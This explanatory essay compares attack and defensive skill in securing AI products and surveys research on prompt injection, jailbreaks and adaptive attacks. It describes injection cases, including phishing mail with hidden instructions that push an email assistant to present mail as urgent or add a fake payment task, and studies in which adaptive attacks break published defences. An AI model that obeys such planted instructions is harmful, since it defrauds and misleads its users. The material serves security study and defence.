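# Attack knowledge and defensive knowledge in building AI products

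## How AI products are attacked and what each side needs to know

AI products, such as chatbots, coding tools and automatic mail readers, are software built around a machine-learning model, most often a large language model. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. People attack AI products, as they do all software. Attack knowledge means knowing where an AI product misbehaves and being able to make it do so. Defensive knowledge means knowing how to remove or contain a weakness while the product keeps doing its job. Whether someone who can break an AI product can also secure it matters to anyone who hires, trains or tests such people, and the answer depends on what each side has to know.

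### An email assistant and its parts

An email assistant, for example, might read a user's mail, look things up in documents and on the web, and send messages. Google's Workspace with Gemini is a real product of roughly this kind, and *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes it from the security team's side.

The model is the central part of the product. It receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developers write in ordinary language and place before everything else. It also receives the user's request and outside content, which is material such as emails, attachments and web pages that neither the developers nor the user wrote. The model can call functions known as tools, such as "search" or "send". Permissions determine what those tools may touch, such as the whole mailbox or one folder,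 and any address or only colleagues' addresses. The surrounding code assembles the text, runs the tool calls, and feeds the results back to the model until the task is done. An AI model that takes actions through tools in this way is called an agent.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) represents the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the outside data. A well-behaved model follows s and u and treats d as material to work on. In an email assistant, anyone who knows the user's address can add to d.

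Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which a single email targeted both a person and their AI assistant. The email carried an ordinary phishing lure, an attachment that led to stolen passwords or malicious software. Hidden instructions in the same email could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent, so that someone who had overlooked it might open it. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

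Attackers have motives besides fraud. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts their aims into four groups, all of which apply to the email assistant. An attacker may want to disable it, manipulate its output (as with the false urgency above), obtain private information, or bypass the owner's restrictions on its use. Those trying to bypass restrictions will often be users, such as someone who wants help writing convincing scam letters.

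Email assistants are hard to protect because the features that make them useful are also useful to attackers. The software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. An assistant that reads and sends mail has all three by design. Tools have also made attacks more dangerous. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security researcher Ariel Fogel's point that a successful attack can now set off a chain of real actions, not just produce a bad answer.

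### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against the wishes of its user or its operator (the company that runs the product). In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the assistant writes something that it will later process, such as an email or a web page. The invoice fraudster works this way. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the system prompt, perhaps to make the assistant reveal that prompt.

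A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden. It targets the model's safety training, so users can attempt it even on a chatbot with no access to tools such as email.

People constantly confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which led Willison (2024) to publish *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", reserved it for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a short note by another blogger, preserves his test that an attack is prompt injection only if something joins trusted and untrusted text. Others define the terms differently. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, a family in which the attacker is always the system's main user. OWASP, a non-profit foundation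 that publishes ranked lists of software risks, defines prompt injection broadly enough to include even a legitimate user's input, if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

Defenders of a product benefit more from asking who is attacking and who gets hurt. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm falls on third parties or the developer. In a direct injection, the user is working against the operator. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public contest built from 41 indirect injection scenarios, and in every one the harmful action was one the user would clearly not want. One example is a mail-sorting agent that marks a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline and loses money.

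The difference changes what a good defence looks like. An assistant can refuse a jailbreaker without failing any legitimate user. But when the attack arrives in a stranger's email, a legitimate user is still waiting for a summary of the morning's messages, and an assistant that refuses to read the email fails that user.

It is hard to say how often these attacks happen. OWASP put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, but a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says teams fight the attack so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried the attack yet, and the count alone can't show which explanation is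 correct.

### Why a model does not keep instructions apart from data

SQL injection in older software looks much the same. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine can never interpret the contents of the form as a command.

NIST compares the flaw behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection, since in both cases instructions and data share a channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says he thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine handles commands differently from data, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text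 so far. The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for the email. He therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged go-between that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into acting on their behalf.

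Developers put markers around each stretch of text to label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give some sources more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models' internal activity reflects those labels. They trained simple classifiers on that activity, using identical passages that differed only in their label, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When they then tested passages that sounded like a user but were labeled as tool output, the passages still registered mostly as user text.

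Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2 percent where it measured lowest to 70 percent where it measured highest. That correlation could have another cause, but in a separate experiment the researchers removed the telltale style from their test attacks while keeping the content, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that the models were relying on how a text sounds.

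Better labels would not show whether a claim is true. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no command disguised as data, but the statement may be false, and the assistant may have no way to check. If the assistant ignores every such claim, it will also ignore the honest ones.

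They also ran two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a detector (a separate classifier that flags suspicious inputs), over 8,400 emails. Half of the emails asserted some authority for the assistant to act, and the other half were identical except that they did not. Neither version distinguished the two halves much better than chance. The detectors received only the email, not what the user had authorised, so they could not determine whether the assistant really had that authority. Any filter that inspects messages in isolation has the same limitation.

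### Threat models and success rates

Calling an email assistant "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A modest one for the assistant might describe a fraudster who wants to redirect a payment, knows the user's email address and can send mail, but never sees what the assistant does with that mail.

Damianakis and Psounis, who built an automated attacker for testing agents, used a far more generous threat model. Their attacker can place text in the data that the agent reads, and it knows what task the user has set. It does not know the system prompt, the model's internals or which defences are running. After each try, it learns whether it succeeded and receives a transcript of what the agent did. It can try again up to a fixed limit. Criminals rarely have this much information, and they risk getting caught each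 time they fail, so Damianakis and Psounis say that their figures do not estimate real-world risk. They chose these conditions to expose any weaknesses that remain in a model that already resists the standard attacks.

Attack success rate is the share of either attempts or scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal, and the two can differ greatly. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of working, the rate per attempt is 1 percent, but an attacker who gets 100 attempts at each scenario will succeed in about 63 percent of scenarios (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). When Damianakis and Psounis tested one open model, their fixed opening attack broke 10.4 percent of scenarios on the first attempt. With up to 529 attempts per scenario to rework failed attacks, the figure was 67 percent.

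*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports a result from the summer of 2026. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant and try to extract a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got it. This suggests that not just any amateur can carry out such an attack, but the test covered only one scenario with one goal. The model's maker had specifically trained it to resist injection, and the assistant was under instructions not to reply to anyone. The volume of email also made the test easy to recognize. After about 500 emails, the assistant's memory file contained a note that this looked like a coordinated security exercise.

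A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. Success rates can differ greatly between the two. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recorded a success rate under 1 percent for static attacks on an email assistant and 96.7 percent for adaptive ones.

### Four abilities

Suppose someone gets the email assistant to add a false payment task to a user's list. Dealing with this requires the ability to find the weakness, explain its cause, fix it without harming the product, and show that the fix works.

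Finding an attack takes imagination, patience and a feel for what models respond to, but it doesn't require understanding why the attack works. The automated attacker in *AUTOPI* uses only transcripts and outcomes, with no access to the model's internals. People had been injecting prompts for more than three years before Ye and colleagues published their account of what happens inside the model when an injection succeeds.

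Explaining a successful attack means working out which part of the product failed. The model may have treated a stranger's sentence as the user's, or treated a false statement that the supplier had changed banks as true. The surrounding code may have passed the email along without a label, or the task tool may have accepted changes to payment details without any check. These failures could all look identical from outside, but each needs a different repair. An attacker can manage without an explanation, but a good one is useful to attackers too. Ye and colleagues used theirs to design a new attack, which succeeded in about 60 percent of attempts on models that standard attacks had hardly ever broken.

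Attackers don't need to know how to repair a product, and skill at breaking one teaches little about repairing it. Anyone can stop the payment fraud by cutting the assistant off from all outside mail, but an accounts department would then have no reason to keep it. Requiring a person to approve any change of payment details, as Barracuda recommends, leaves the assistant much more useful. To choose well between such options, a defender has to know what users do in their work, how many confirmations they will tolerate before they click through without reading, and where in the code the check belongs. Some repairs, such as withholding powerful tools whenever the model is handling a stranger's email, require no knowledge of any particular attack.

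Fixes can also cause unintended harm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a model trained to resist prompt injection with the ordinary model it came from. Both had instructions to summarise emails and raise an alert about suspicious content. Neither sent any message it shouldn't have, but the ordinary model flagged 89.8 percent of the planted instructions and the specially trained one only 54.6 percent. A team that checked only whether the attacks succeeded would have missed this difference.

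Showing that the repair holds requires knowledge of attacks again. Google engineers, as Gavish describes it, simulate attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the new defence on and off, then compare the results to isolate what the defence contributes. However, the simulated attacks are variants of ones Google has already catalogued, and outsiders may use others. So someone has to try new attacks on the repaired assistant and check that it still handles honest invoices. This is harder than the original break-in, which required only one way in, because the defender needs grounds for believing that no serious way in is left.

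An attacker must be able to find weaknesses and benefits from being able to explain them. A defender must be able to repair weaknesses and show that the repairs hold, and most repairs also require being able to explain the weakness. Defenders need weaknesses found too, but other people can do that for them. Google learns of weaknesses from specialist attack teams, automated tools, outside researchers who collect rewards, and attacks that strangers have made public. Its security staff then reproduce each one, check it for duplicates, classify it and assign it to whoever owns the affected part. With the work divided this way, no one person needs all four abilities.

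## Whether people who can break systems also build safer ones

A company can have different people find flaws, explain them, repair them and check the repairs, but many security professionals believe that someone who learns to break systems also learns to protect them. The belief is much older than language models, and most of the evidence about it comes from ordinary software.

### The security mindset

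*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008), by a cryptographer who writes about security for the general public, is the best-known account of how attackers think. Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card for the buyer to fill in with an address where the company could send some. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier was interested in the fact that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote down.

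Schneier argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. His example is a student who collected her car after a service just by telling the attendant her last name. She wondered who else could collect a car that way, and wrote it up for a university course in computer security. Schneier blames the lack of this mindset for insecure voting machines, medical devices and payment cards. He suspects that it is much harder to teach than technical subjects such as cryptography.

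His essay is mostly about noticing weaknesses. He says that designers who learned the mindset would make more secure systems, but he doesn't explain how someone who has spotted the dealership's weakness would decide what to do about it. He sets aside whether the dealership is liable for a stolen car, and whether its insurance would pay, as "domain expertise", but someone choosing a fix needs that kind of knowledge.

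Several readers objected in the comments below the essay that good engineers already think about failure. Another, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly plan for unintelligent failures, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security people plan for an opponent looking for the weak point. Colin Percival, in a reply called *Security is Mathematics*, denied that the mindset is special to security professionals and said that universities have trained people in it for centuries. If he is right, people can learn to question hidden assumptions without attacking anything.

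Emmett Shear, a programmer who handled both building and security at a company he founded, said he could never do both on the same day. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that even people with both skills may not use them together.

### The argument for a single skill

People who believe that breaking and protecting systems are one skill assume that defenders have to foresee attacks, that foreseeing an attack requires being able to mount it, and that anyone who can mount an attack can use the same ability to repair the weakness.

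Teachers still make a version of this argument. Lloyd (2026), writing on a textbook publisher's blog, says that most cybersecurity students will spend their careers defending networks, and that typically only 10 percent work on red teams, which attack systems to test them. He still wants all students to learn to attack, so that they understand how well particular defences work. That is a reason for defenders to know about attacks, but a person can judge defences well without being able to design one.

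The same people may be best at both breaking and building systems because able, experienced people tend to be good at many things. This correlation could exist even if practice at one did nothing for the other. Skills transfer only if learning to break systems makes a person better at building or repairing them. To show transfer, researchers have to compare people who learned to attack with similar people who didn't. A correlation can help an employer decide whom to hire, but the employer needs evidence of transfer to decide what to teach existing staff.

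### Foreseeing attacks and mounting them

The most detailed evidence comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest that researchers at the University of Maryland designed because most security contests test only breaking or patching. A 2016 paper named after the contest (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues) analysed the 2015 contests. A longer 2019 paper with the same title (Parker, Hicks and colleagues) added one from 2016, bringing the total to 156 teams. Most contestants had just finished a series of online security courses, and on average they had been programming for nine or ten years.

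Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. Teams first wrote a program to a specification that included security goals. They then received the other teams' source code and submitted test cases that made those programs fail. In the last phase, the builders could repair the flaws others had found. In one contest, teams built a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system. In another, they built a cash machine and the bank it communicates with, and in a third, a database server shared by several users.

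Some programs were insecure because their builders had apparently not foreseen an obvious attack. Many of the gallery logs had no encryption or no protection against tampering, and Parker and colleagues presume that the builders did not appreciate the need. Many of the cash machines could not distinguish a new message from a repeated one, so an attacker on the network could record a withdrawal and make the bank repeat it.

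But some of the teams whose programs held up hadn't thought much about attacks themselves. They used established encryption libraries that offer few chances to make a mistake, and an attacker would have had to break the library to get into their cash machines. These teams benefited because the people who wrote those libraries had thought hard about attacks.

The choice of programming language also mattered. Programs in statically typed languages such as Java or Go had about one eleventh the odds of a discovered security bug that C or C++ programs had, although the margin of error is wide (from about a half to a fiftieth). In the 2016 analysis, the difference between languages was no longer statistically significant when Ruef and colleagues excluded crashes, which in these contests meant errors in handling memory. Java largely prevents such errors, so a programmer who chose it for convenience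 might be protected from a whole class of attacks without having heard of them.

Someone has to foresee the attack, or at least the kind of attack, but it doesn't have to be the person who builds the product.

People can also foresee an attack without being able to carry it out. Schneier's student did not have to steal a car to see how it could be done. In the database contest, Parker and colleagues saw no sophisticated attacks, only tests of unusual cases. One common flaw was that a user kept access to data even after the person who had granted it lost their own access. A careful builder could have worked that out on paper. Some of the attacks on the cash machines took more skill. One team worked out a customer's balance, despite the encryption, by watching which withdrawals succeeded. Someone who had never tried to attack an encrypted system might well not think of that.

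Daniel Votipka studied how hackers and software testers find weaknesses. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, he reports that experts and non-experts search by the same process, and that the difference between them is the variety of security experience they can draw on. This fits better with the view that people find the kinds of weakness they have met before than with the idea of a special mindset that only some people have. Attacking systems is one way to meet those weaknesses, and reading bug reports or fixing other people's mistakes may be another. Votipka observed people whose experience already differed, so his work can't show how much any of these would help a beginner. It also covers only finding weaknesses, not repairing them.

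### One way in

Finding one way into a product is much easier than closing every one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a product has 20 serious weaknesses, and a skilled defender has a 95 percent chance of finding and closing each one. The chance of closing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Now suppose an attacker works on the same product before anyone has repaired it, with only a 5 percent chance of finding each weakness. The attacker will find at least one about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If that attacker defended the product instead, they would on average find one weakness and leave 19 open.

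The numbers are only illustrative, because real weaknesses are not independent of one another. Still, they show how someone can be good enough to succeed as an attacker and nowhere near good enough to defend, since defending requires breadth and an attacker can get by with one working technique.

Defenders have their own advantage because they choose the design. In the database contest, the most successful teams put all the checks on who may read or change what into a single function, which blocks many kinds of attack at once. Other teams repeated the checks for each command and had to get them right every time. Designing the single function takes knowledge of how to organise a program, and a person could spend years breaking into databases without learning that.

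### Builders who break

In the Maryland contests, success at building was associated with finding more security bugs. In the 2016 analysis, breaking teams that had also qualified as builders, by producing a program that passed all the correctness tests, found an estimated 5.4 more security bugs than other breaking teams, after adjusting for team size and contest (p = 0.012). When Parker and colleagues added the third contest, the estimate fell to 4.0 bugs (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 7.92, p = 0.045), so the true advantage could be large or almost nothing. Neither analysis found a statistically significant advantage in the overall breaking score, which also counted bugs unrelated to security.

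It isn't clear that building made these teams better at breaking. Of the 141 breaking teams in the later analysis, 115 had qualified as builders. Of the other 26, 18 had tried to build the program and failed, and the researchers acknowledge in both papers that these teams may simply have been weaker programmers. The successful builders had also just spent two weeks on the problem they were now attacking, so they may have learned only where that particular program tends to go wrong. Teams weren't randomly assigned to build or not, and the researchers say their results show correlation, not causation.

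The finding also fails to support the single-skill argument because it suggests that good builders make good breakers, and the argument depends on the reverse. The contest could not test the reverse because every team built first and broke afterwards. Ruef and colleagues warned against assuming that good breakers will be good builders, and their data do not contradict the warning.

Team size was another hint that breaking and building are different tasks. Breaking teams found about 1.2 more security bugs for each additional member, plausibly because people can easily divide up code and search it separately. In the 2016 analysis, larger building teams had no such advantage, perhaps because writing a program together takes more coordination. When the third contest was included, larger teams seemed to write safer programs, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

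The repair phase might have provided more evidence, but too many teams skipped it. Builders' fixes addressed 23 percent of the valid bug reports in the gallery contest, 38 percent in the cash-machine contest and 45 percent in the database contest. Many low-scoring teams fixed nothing. The researchers suspected that these teams had no hope of winning or had already done enough to pass their course. They offered some prizes to lower-ranked teams in the database contest, but this made no measurable difference.

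### Teaching people to attack

A researcher can test whether attack skills transfer to defense by teaching some students mainly to attack and others mainly to defend, then giving both groups the same test. Martin Mink did roughly this in his doctoral thesis at the University of Mannheim, after he and Felix Freiling had asked which approach teaches security better. He designed two introductory courses, each with theory and practical work, and a test of security knowledge. The results favored the course that focused on attacks, but the difference was not significant.

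In *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, Mink and Greifeneder (2010) summed up their comparison as a tendency in favour of the offensive approach. Hynninen is less cautious in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, writing that the approach "has been demonstrated to lead to better learning results". Mink's comparison does not demonstrate that, but it doesn't show that the two approaches are equally good either, since a study can easily miss a modest difference. Mink also measured knowledge of security, so even a clear result would not have shown whether the students could build something that withstands an attack.

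In *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, Kranch (2019) compared the content of courses rather than the performance of students. He took 116 core concepts from standard curricula and checked textbooks, syllabuses and lab manuals to see whether offensive teaching, defensive teaching or both covered each one. Both covered 97 of the concepts, only offensive teaching covered 6, and only defensive teaching covered 13.

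The overlap is large, but courses can cover the same concept in very different depth. Kranch judged that offensive courses went considerably deeper on 32 of the concepts, including reverse engineering and vulnerability assessment, and that defensive courses did so on 13, including monitoring and recovery from a breach. He also left out 19 concepts that either kind of course could teach, such as documentation, policy and communication. These make up much of the work of getting a fix into a product that other people own.

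Kranch concludes that students should start with attacks, even if they intend to become defenders. His reasons are mostly about motivation. He thinks attacking develops the security mindset, teaches persistence and makes students want to keep learning. He may be right, but he was arguing for the offensive approach and sorted the concepts himself, and the paper has no data on what students later built.

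### Attacking and defending language models

Two contests let people both attack and defend language models. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which GPT-3.5 Turbo controlled access to each player's bank account. Players wrote instructions meant to make the model grant access only to someone who entered the right code. They gained money when they got past another player's instructions, and a smaller amount when their own instructions stopped an attack. The resulting dataset contains more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences.

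Players studied the attacks that had worked on their own accounts and added the useful parts to their attacks on others, and effective tricks spread through the game within weeks. Here attack knowledge helped people mount more attacks. Players defended their accounts in simpler ways, typically by telling the model what to do, warning it not to trust the input, or marking where the input began and ended.

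Players found one clever way to use attack knowledge for defence. They discovered that when the model tried to write a certain unusual string of characters, the provider's service often returned an error partway through the answer. A defender could use this to block an attack, but it would be no good in a real product because it would cause outages.

Each player has a number in the published data, so someone could check whether the best attackers also wrote the best defences. Toyer and colleagues concentrated on attack strategies and on how well different models resisted them, and did not make that comparison in their main text.

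The following year, a contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, scored both skills. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes its two phases. Teams first wrote defences, which could include instructions to the model and filters on its answers, to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 from revealing a six-character secret. Teams then tried to extract the secrets behind the other teams' defences. They could enter either phase or both.

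Two of the three teams with the best defences, WreckTheLine and Hestia, were also among the three with the best attacks. If all 39 teams that submitted defences had also attacked, and the two skills were unrelated, an overlap of two or more would occur only about 1 percent of the time. But many teams that enter a contest hardly compete, and if just ten had made a serious effort, the chance would be about 18 percent. The overlap is some evidence that the two skills are correlated, but not that learning one improves the other, since the two teams may just have had more time or experience than the rest.

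The contest does suggest how one skill might help with the other. Participants often assumed that other teams' defences would resemble their own, and they were usually right. All three winning defences contained decoys, which are fake secrets meant to mislead an attacker, and the most successful attackers worked out which secrets were fake. A team that has just written decoys can recognise them more easily. However, one of the winning attack teams got past decoys without being among the best defenders. As in Maryland, building seems to have helped somewhat with breaking, rather than the reverse.

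Skill at attacking did not enable anyone to write a safe defence. Attackers got past all 44 accepted defences at least once, including those of the two teams that excelled at both tasks, though they extracted a secret in only 4 percent of the 137,063 recorded chats. The conditions favoured the attackers, because defenders could not change anything once the attacks began and had only instructions and filters to work with, on models that are now several generations old.

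### From breaking to repairing

The step from mounting an attack to repairing the weakness has the least evidence. The SaTML organisers tested each defence on ordinary requests to check that the model stayed useful. Teams submitted 72 defences and the organisers accepted 44 after this check, so keeping the model useful was evidently hard too.

*Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* describes a class exercise that is close to a test of whether attacking programs helps people repair them. Students write a program that is supposed to enforce a security rule, then attack one another's programs. Afterwards, each student receives a working attack that a classmate used against their program. To turn this into a test, a teacher could pick half the class at random to skip the attacking stage, then give all the students the same broken program to repair. The teacher would count the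 repairs that withstand new attacks and still let legitimate users do their work.

No published study of people who secure AI products appears to have tested whether those who can break such products also build safer ones. For now, a record of breaking AI products is good evidence that a person can find weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that they can fix them.

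## Why judging a defence takes an attacker's skill

For most AI defences, the only way to check that they work is to attack them, so the result depends heavily on the attacker's skill. This is the best argument that attack knowledge and defensive knowledge overlap, because a team without access to a competent attacker can't tell whether its defence does anything. The main exceptions are designs that limit what an agent can do regardless of what text it reads.

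### What a failed attack shows

Suppose a team adds a filter to its email assistant and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the filter is sound. A weak attacker, who can get past only 5 percent of unsound filters, tries to get past this one and fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the filter is sound is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 51 percent, so the team has learned almost nothing. If the attacker could get past 90 percent of unsound filters, the same failure would raise the chance to about 91 percent. Real filters vary in quality rather than being simply sound or unsound, but the attacker's strength matters in the same way.

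A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. It is usually a weak test of a defence, because nobody revises the attacks when they fail and the developers may have built the defence with those attacks in mind. But it is easy to run and repeat, and it will catch a defence that someone has accidentally switched off.

A static test can even fail to distinguish a defence from no defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran a standard fixed attack against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The attack never succeeded, whether the agent had one of seven defences or none. They then used attack software that revised its attempts in response to what the agent did. It succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios with no defence, and in 47 to 81 percent with one, depending on the defence.

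### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. This is the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. In 1883 he published six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy, so that it would do no harm if the enemy got hold of it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

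An army can quickly change a key but not a cipher that all its units use, and a secret that many people share is likely to get out. The design of an AI defence is also hard to keep secret. Employees know it, researchers may have published it, and anyone with an account can experiment with the product. If the defence depends on attackers not knowing its design, a single leak could force the team to start again.

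The principle requires a company to judge its defences as if attackers had read the documentation, which means giving the testers that documentation. The company does not have to publish its defences.

Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called MELON, which runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless hidden one. If the model attempts the same action in both runs, MELON takes this as a sign that instructions in the outside data caused it. On one model, the attack software got past MELON in 76 percent of scenarios when given no information about the defence, and in 95 percent when given full information about how it worked. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but MELON would still have failed in most scenarios.

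### Twelve published defences

MELON was one of 12 defences in the study, which Nasr and colleagues first released in October 2025 and later took to USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They chose defences from four families:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material, for instance by marking which parts to trust or by repeating the user's request at the end.
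- Training defences teach the model to resist, using examples of attacks.
- Filtering defences put a detector in front of the model or behind it.
- Hidden-signal defences, such as MELON, rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Most of the teams that built these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the rates rose above 90 percent under adaptive attack. The rate for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2 percent on a static test to 96 percent. Circuit Breakers, a training defence against jailbreaks, failed in every case.

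Existing attack methods were enough for Nasr and colleagues, who adapted them to each defence and ran them with a lot of computing power. The defences' designers could have done much of this, and they knew their own designs better than anyone. Nasr and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, since its designer is often best placed to find the weak points. But knowing the design evidently wasn't enough to produce a serious test. The designers also needed skill at attacking, or perhaps more willingness to see their own work fail.

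The researchers warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences. There was no standard test and they mostly followed the procedure in each original paper, so a defence that failed 100 percent of the time on one set of tasks may be no worse than one that failed 71 percent of the time on another. They wanted to show that the original evaluations were misleading, not to rank the defences.

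They did run seven of the defences on a shared set of scenarios from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks such as handling messages and travel bookings. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each attack succeeded when the agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Family | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 100 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28 | 99 |
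| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21 | 95 |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 26 | 94 |
| Model Armor | Filtering | 28 | 90 |
| Protect AI | Filtering | 15 | 90 |
| MELON | Hidden signal | 0 | 89 |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0 | 71 |

The adaptive results suggest that PIGuard helps somewhat and MELON a little, but someone who saw only the fixed-attack results would think both had solved the problem. The top row gives the same attacker's success rate with no defence. Without it, a reader couldn't tell whether a 90 percent success rate means a defence is useless or stops one attack in ten.

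In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences and got past each more than half the time. One detector flagged 61 percent of the original attacks, but after the researchers adapted the attacks to it, it flagged only 1 percent on one agent and 10 percent on another. They did not report how well the adapted attacks would work against undefended agents, so their results show that attackers can beat these defences but not how much protection remains. They also used only 100 test cases and two small models that were already old, and they assumed an attacker with full access to the internals of both the model and the defence.

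### People and software as attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked agents for a share of $20,000. The 40 challenges covered ten models and five defences. Participants could see what the agent did with their text, but they didn't know whether a defence was running. Each challenge had at least one successful attacker.

The automated search had also attempted 29 of these scenarios and broke 69 percent of them, with up to 800 tries at each. The participants collectively broke all 29.

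This comparison favours the humans, because many people attacked each scenario, each starting afresh, while the software had a single run and might have done better with several. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the software. So the software was roughly as good as a skilled individual, and the people's advantage came largely from their number and the variety of their ideas.

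Different attack software also finds different weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three language models attack the same targets. Together, the models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though they made about three times as many attempts.

People are also needed to check that a reported success is real. Attack software works to raise a score, and Nasr and colleagues found that it sometimes raised the score without achieving what the attacker wanted. They checked all the attacks by hand. A tester who doesn't understand the attacks could easily report a working defence as broken, or a broken one as working.

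The limits of attack software matter more as models improve. In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis reported tests on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent model. A single fixed attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios. Their adaptive attacker, with up to 529 attempts at each scenario, broke 6, and none of three rival attackers did better. Haiku 5.5 may be very resistant, or all four attackers may have been too weak. The adaptive attacker used a mid-sized open model to write its attacks, and no human attackers took part, so there is still considerable doubt about which explanation is right.

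### Learning from failed attempts

An adaptive attacker makes more attempts than a static test and learns from the ones that fail. Jain and colleagues separated these two advantages. In their benchmark, a language model attacks another model for up to 15 rounds. The attacker keeps the full history, while the defender starts each round without it, as an assistant might when it opens a new email.

In the first round, attacks succeeded 0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By round 15 the attackers had won 7.9 percent of contests against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini, and the rates were still rising.

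To test whether this increase came from learning or just from more tries, the researchers compared two attackers on three scenarios, one that could see its earlier attempts and one that couldn't. Each got 15 tries. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none. The sample is small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), so learning explains it, at least in these scenarios.

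Attacks that work on one target often fail on another. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences. The sequences worked again 67 percent of the time on the model they had originally beaten, but only 12 percent of the time on other models. A team that borrows attacks from someone else's tests may therefore get a reassuring result even if its own system is vulnerable.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a large public contest whose results show that the source of the list matters a great deal. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

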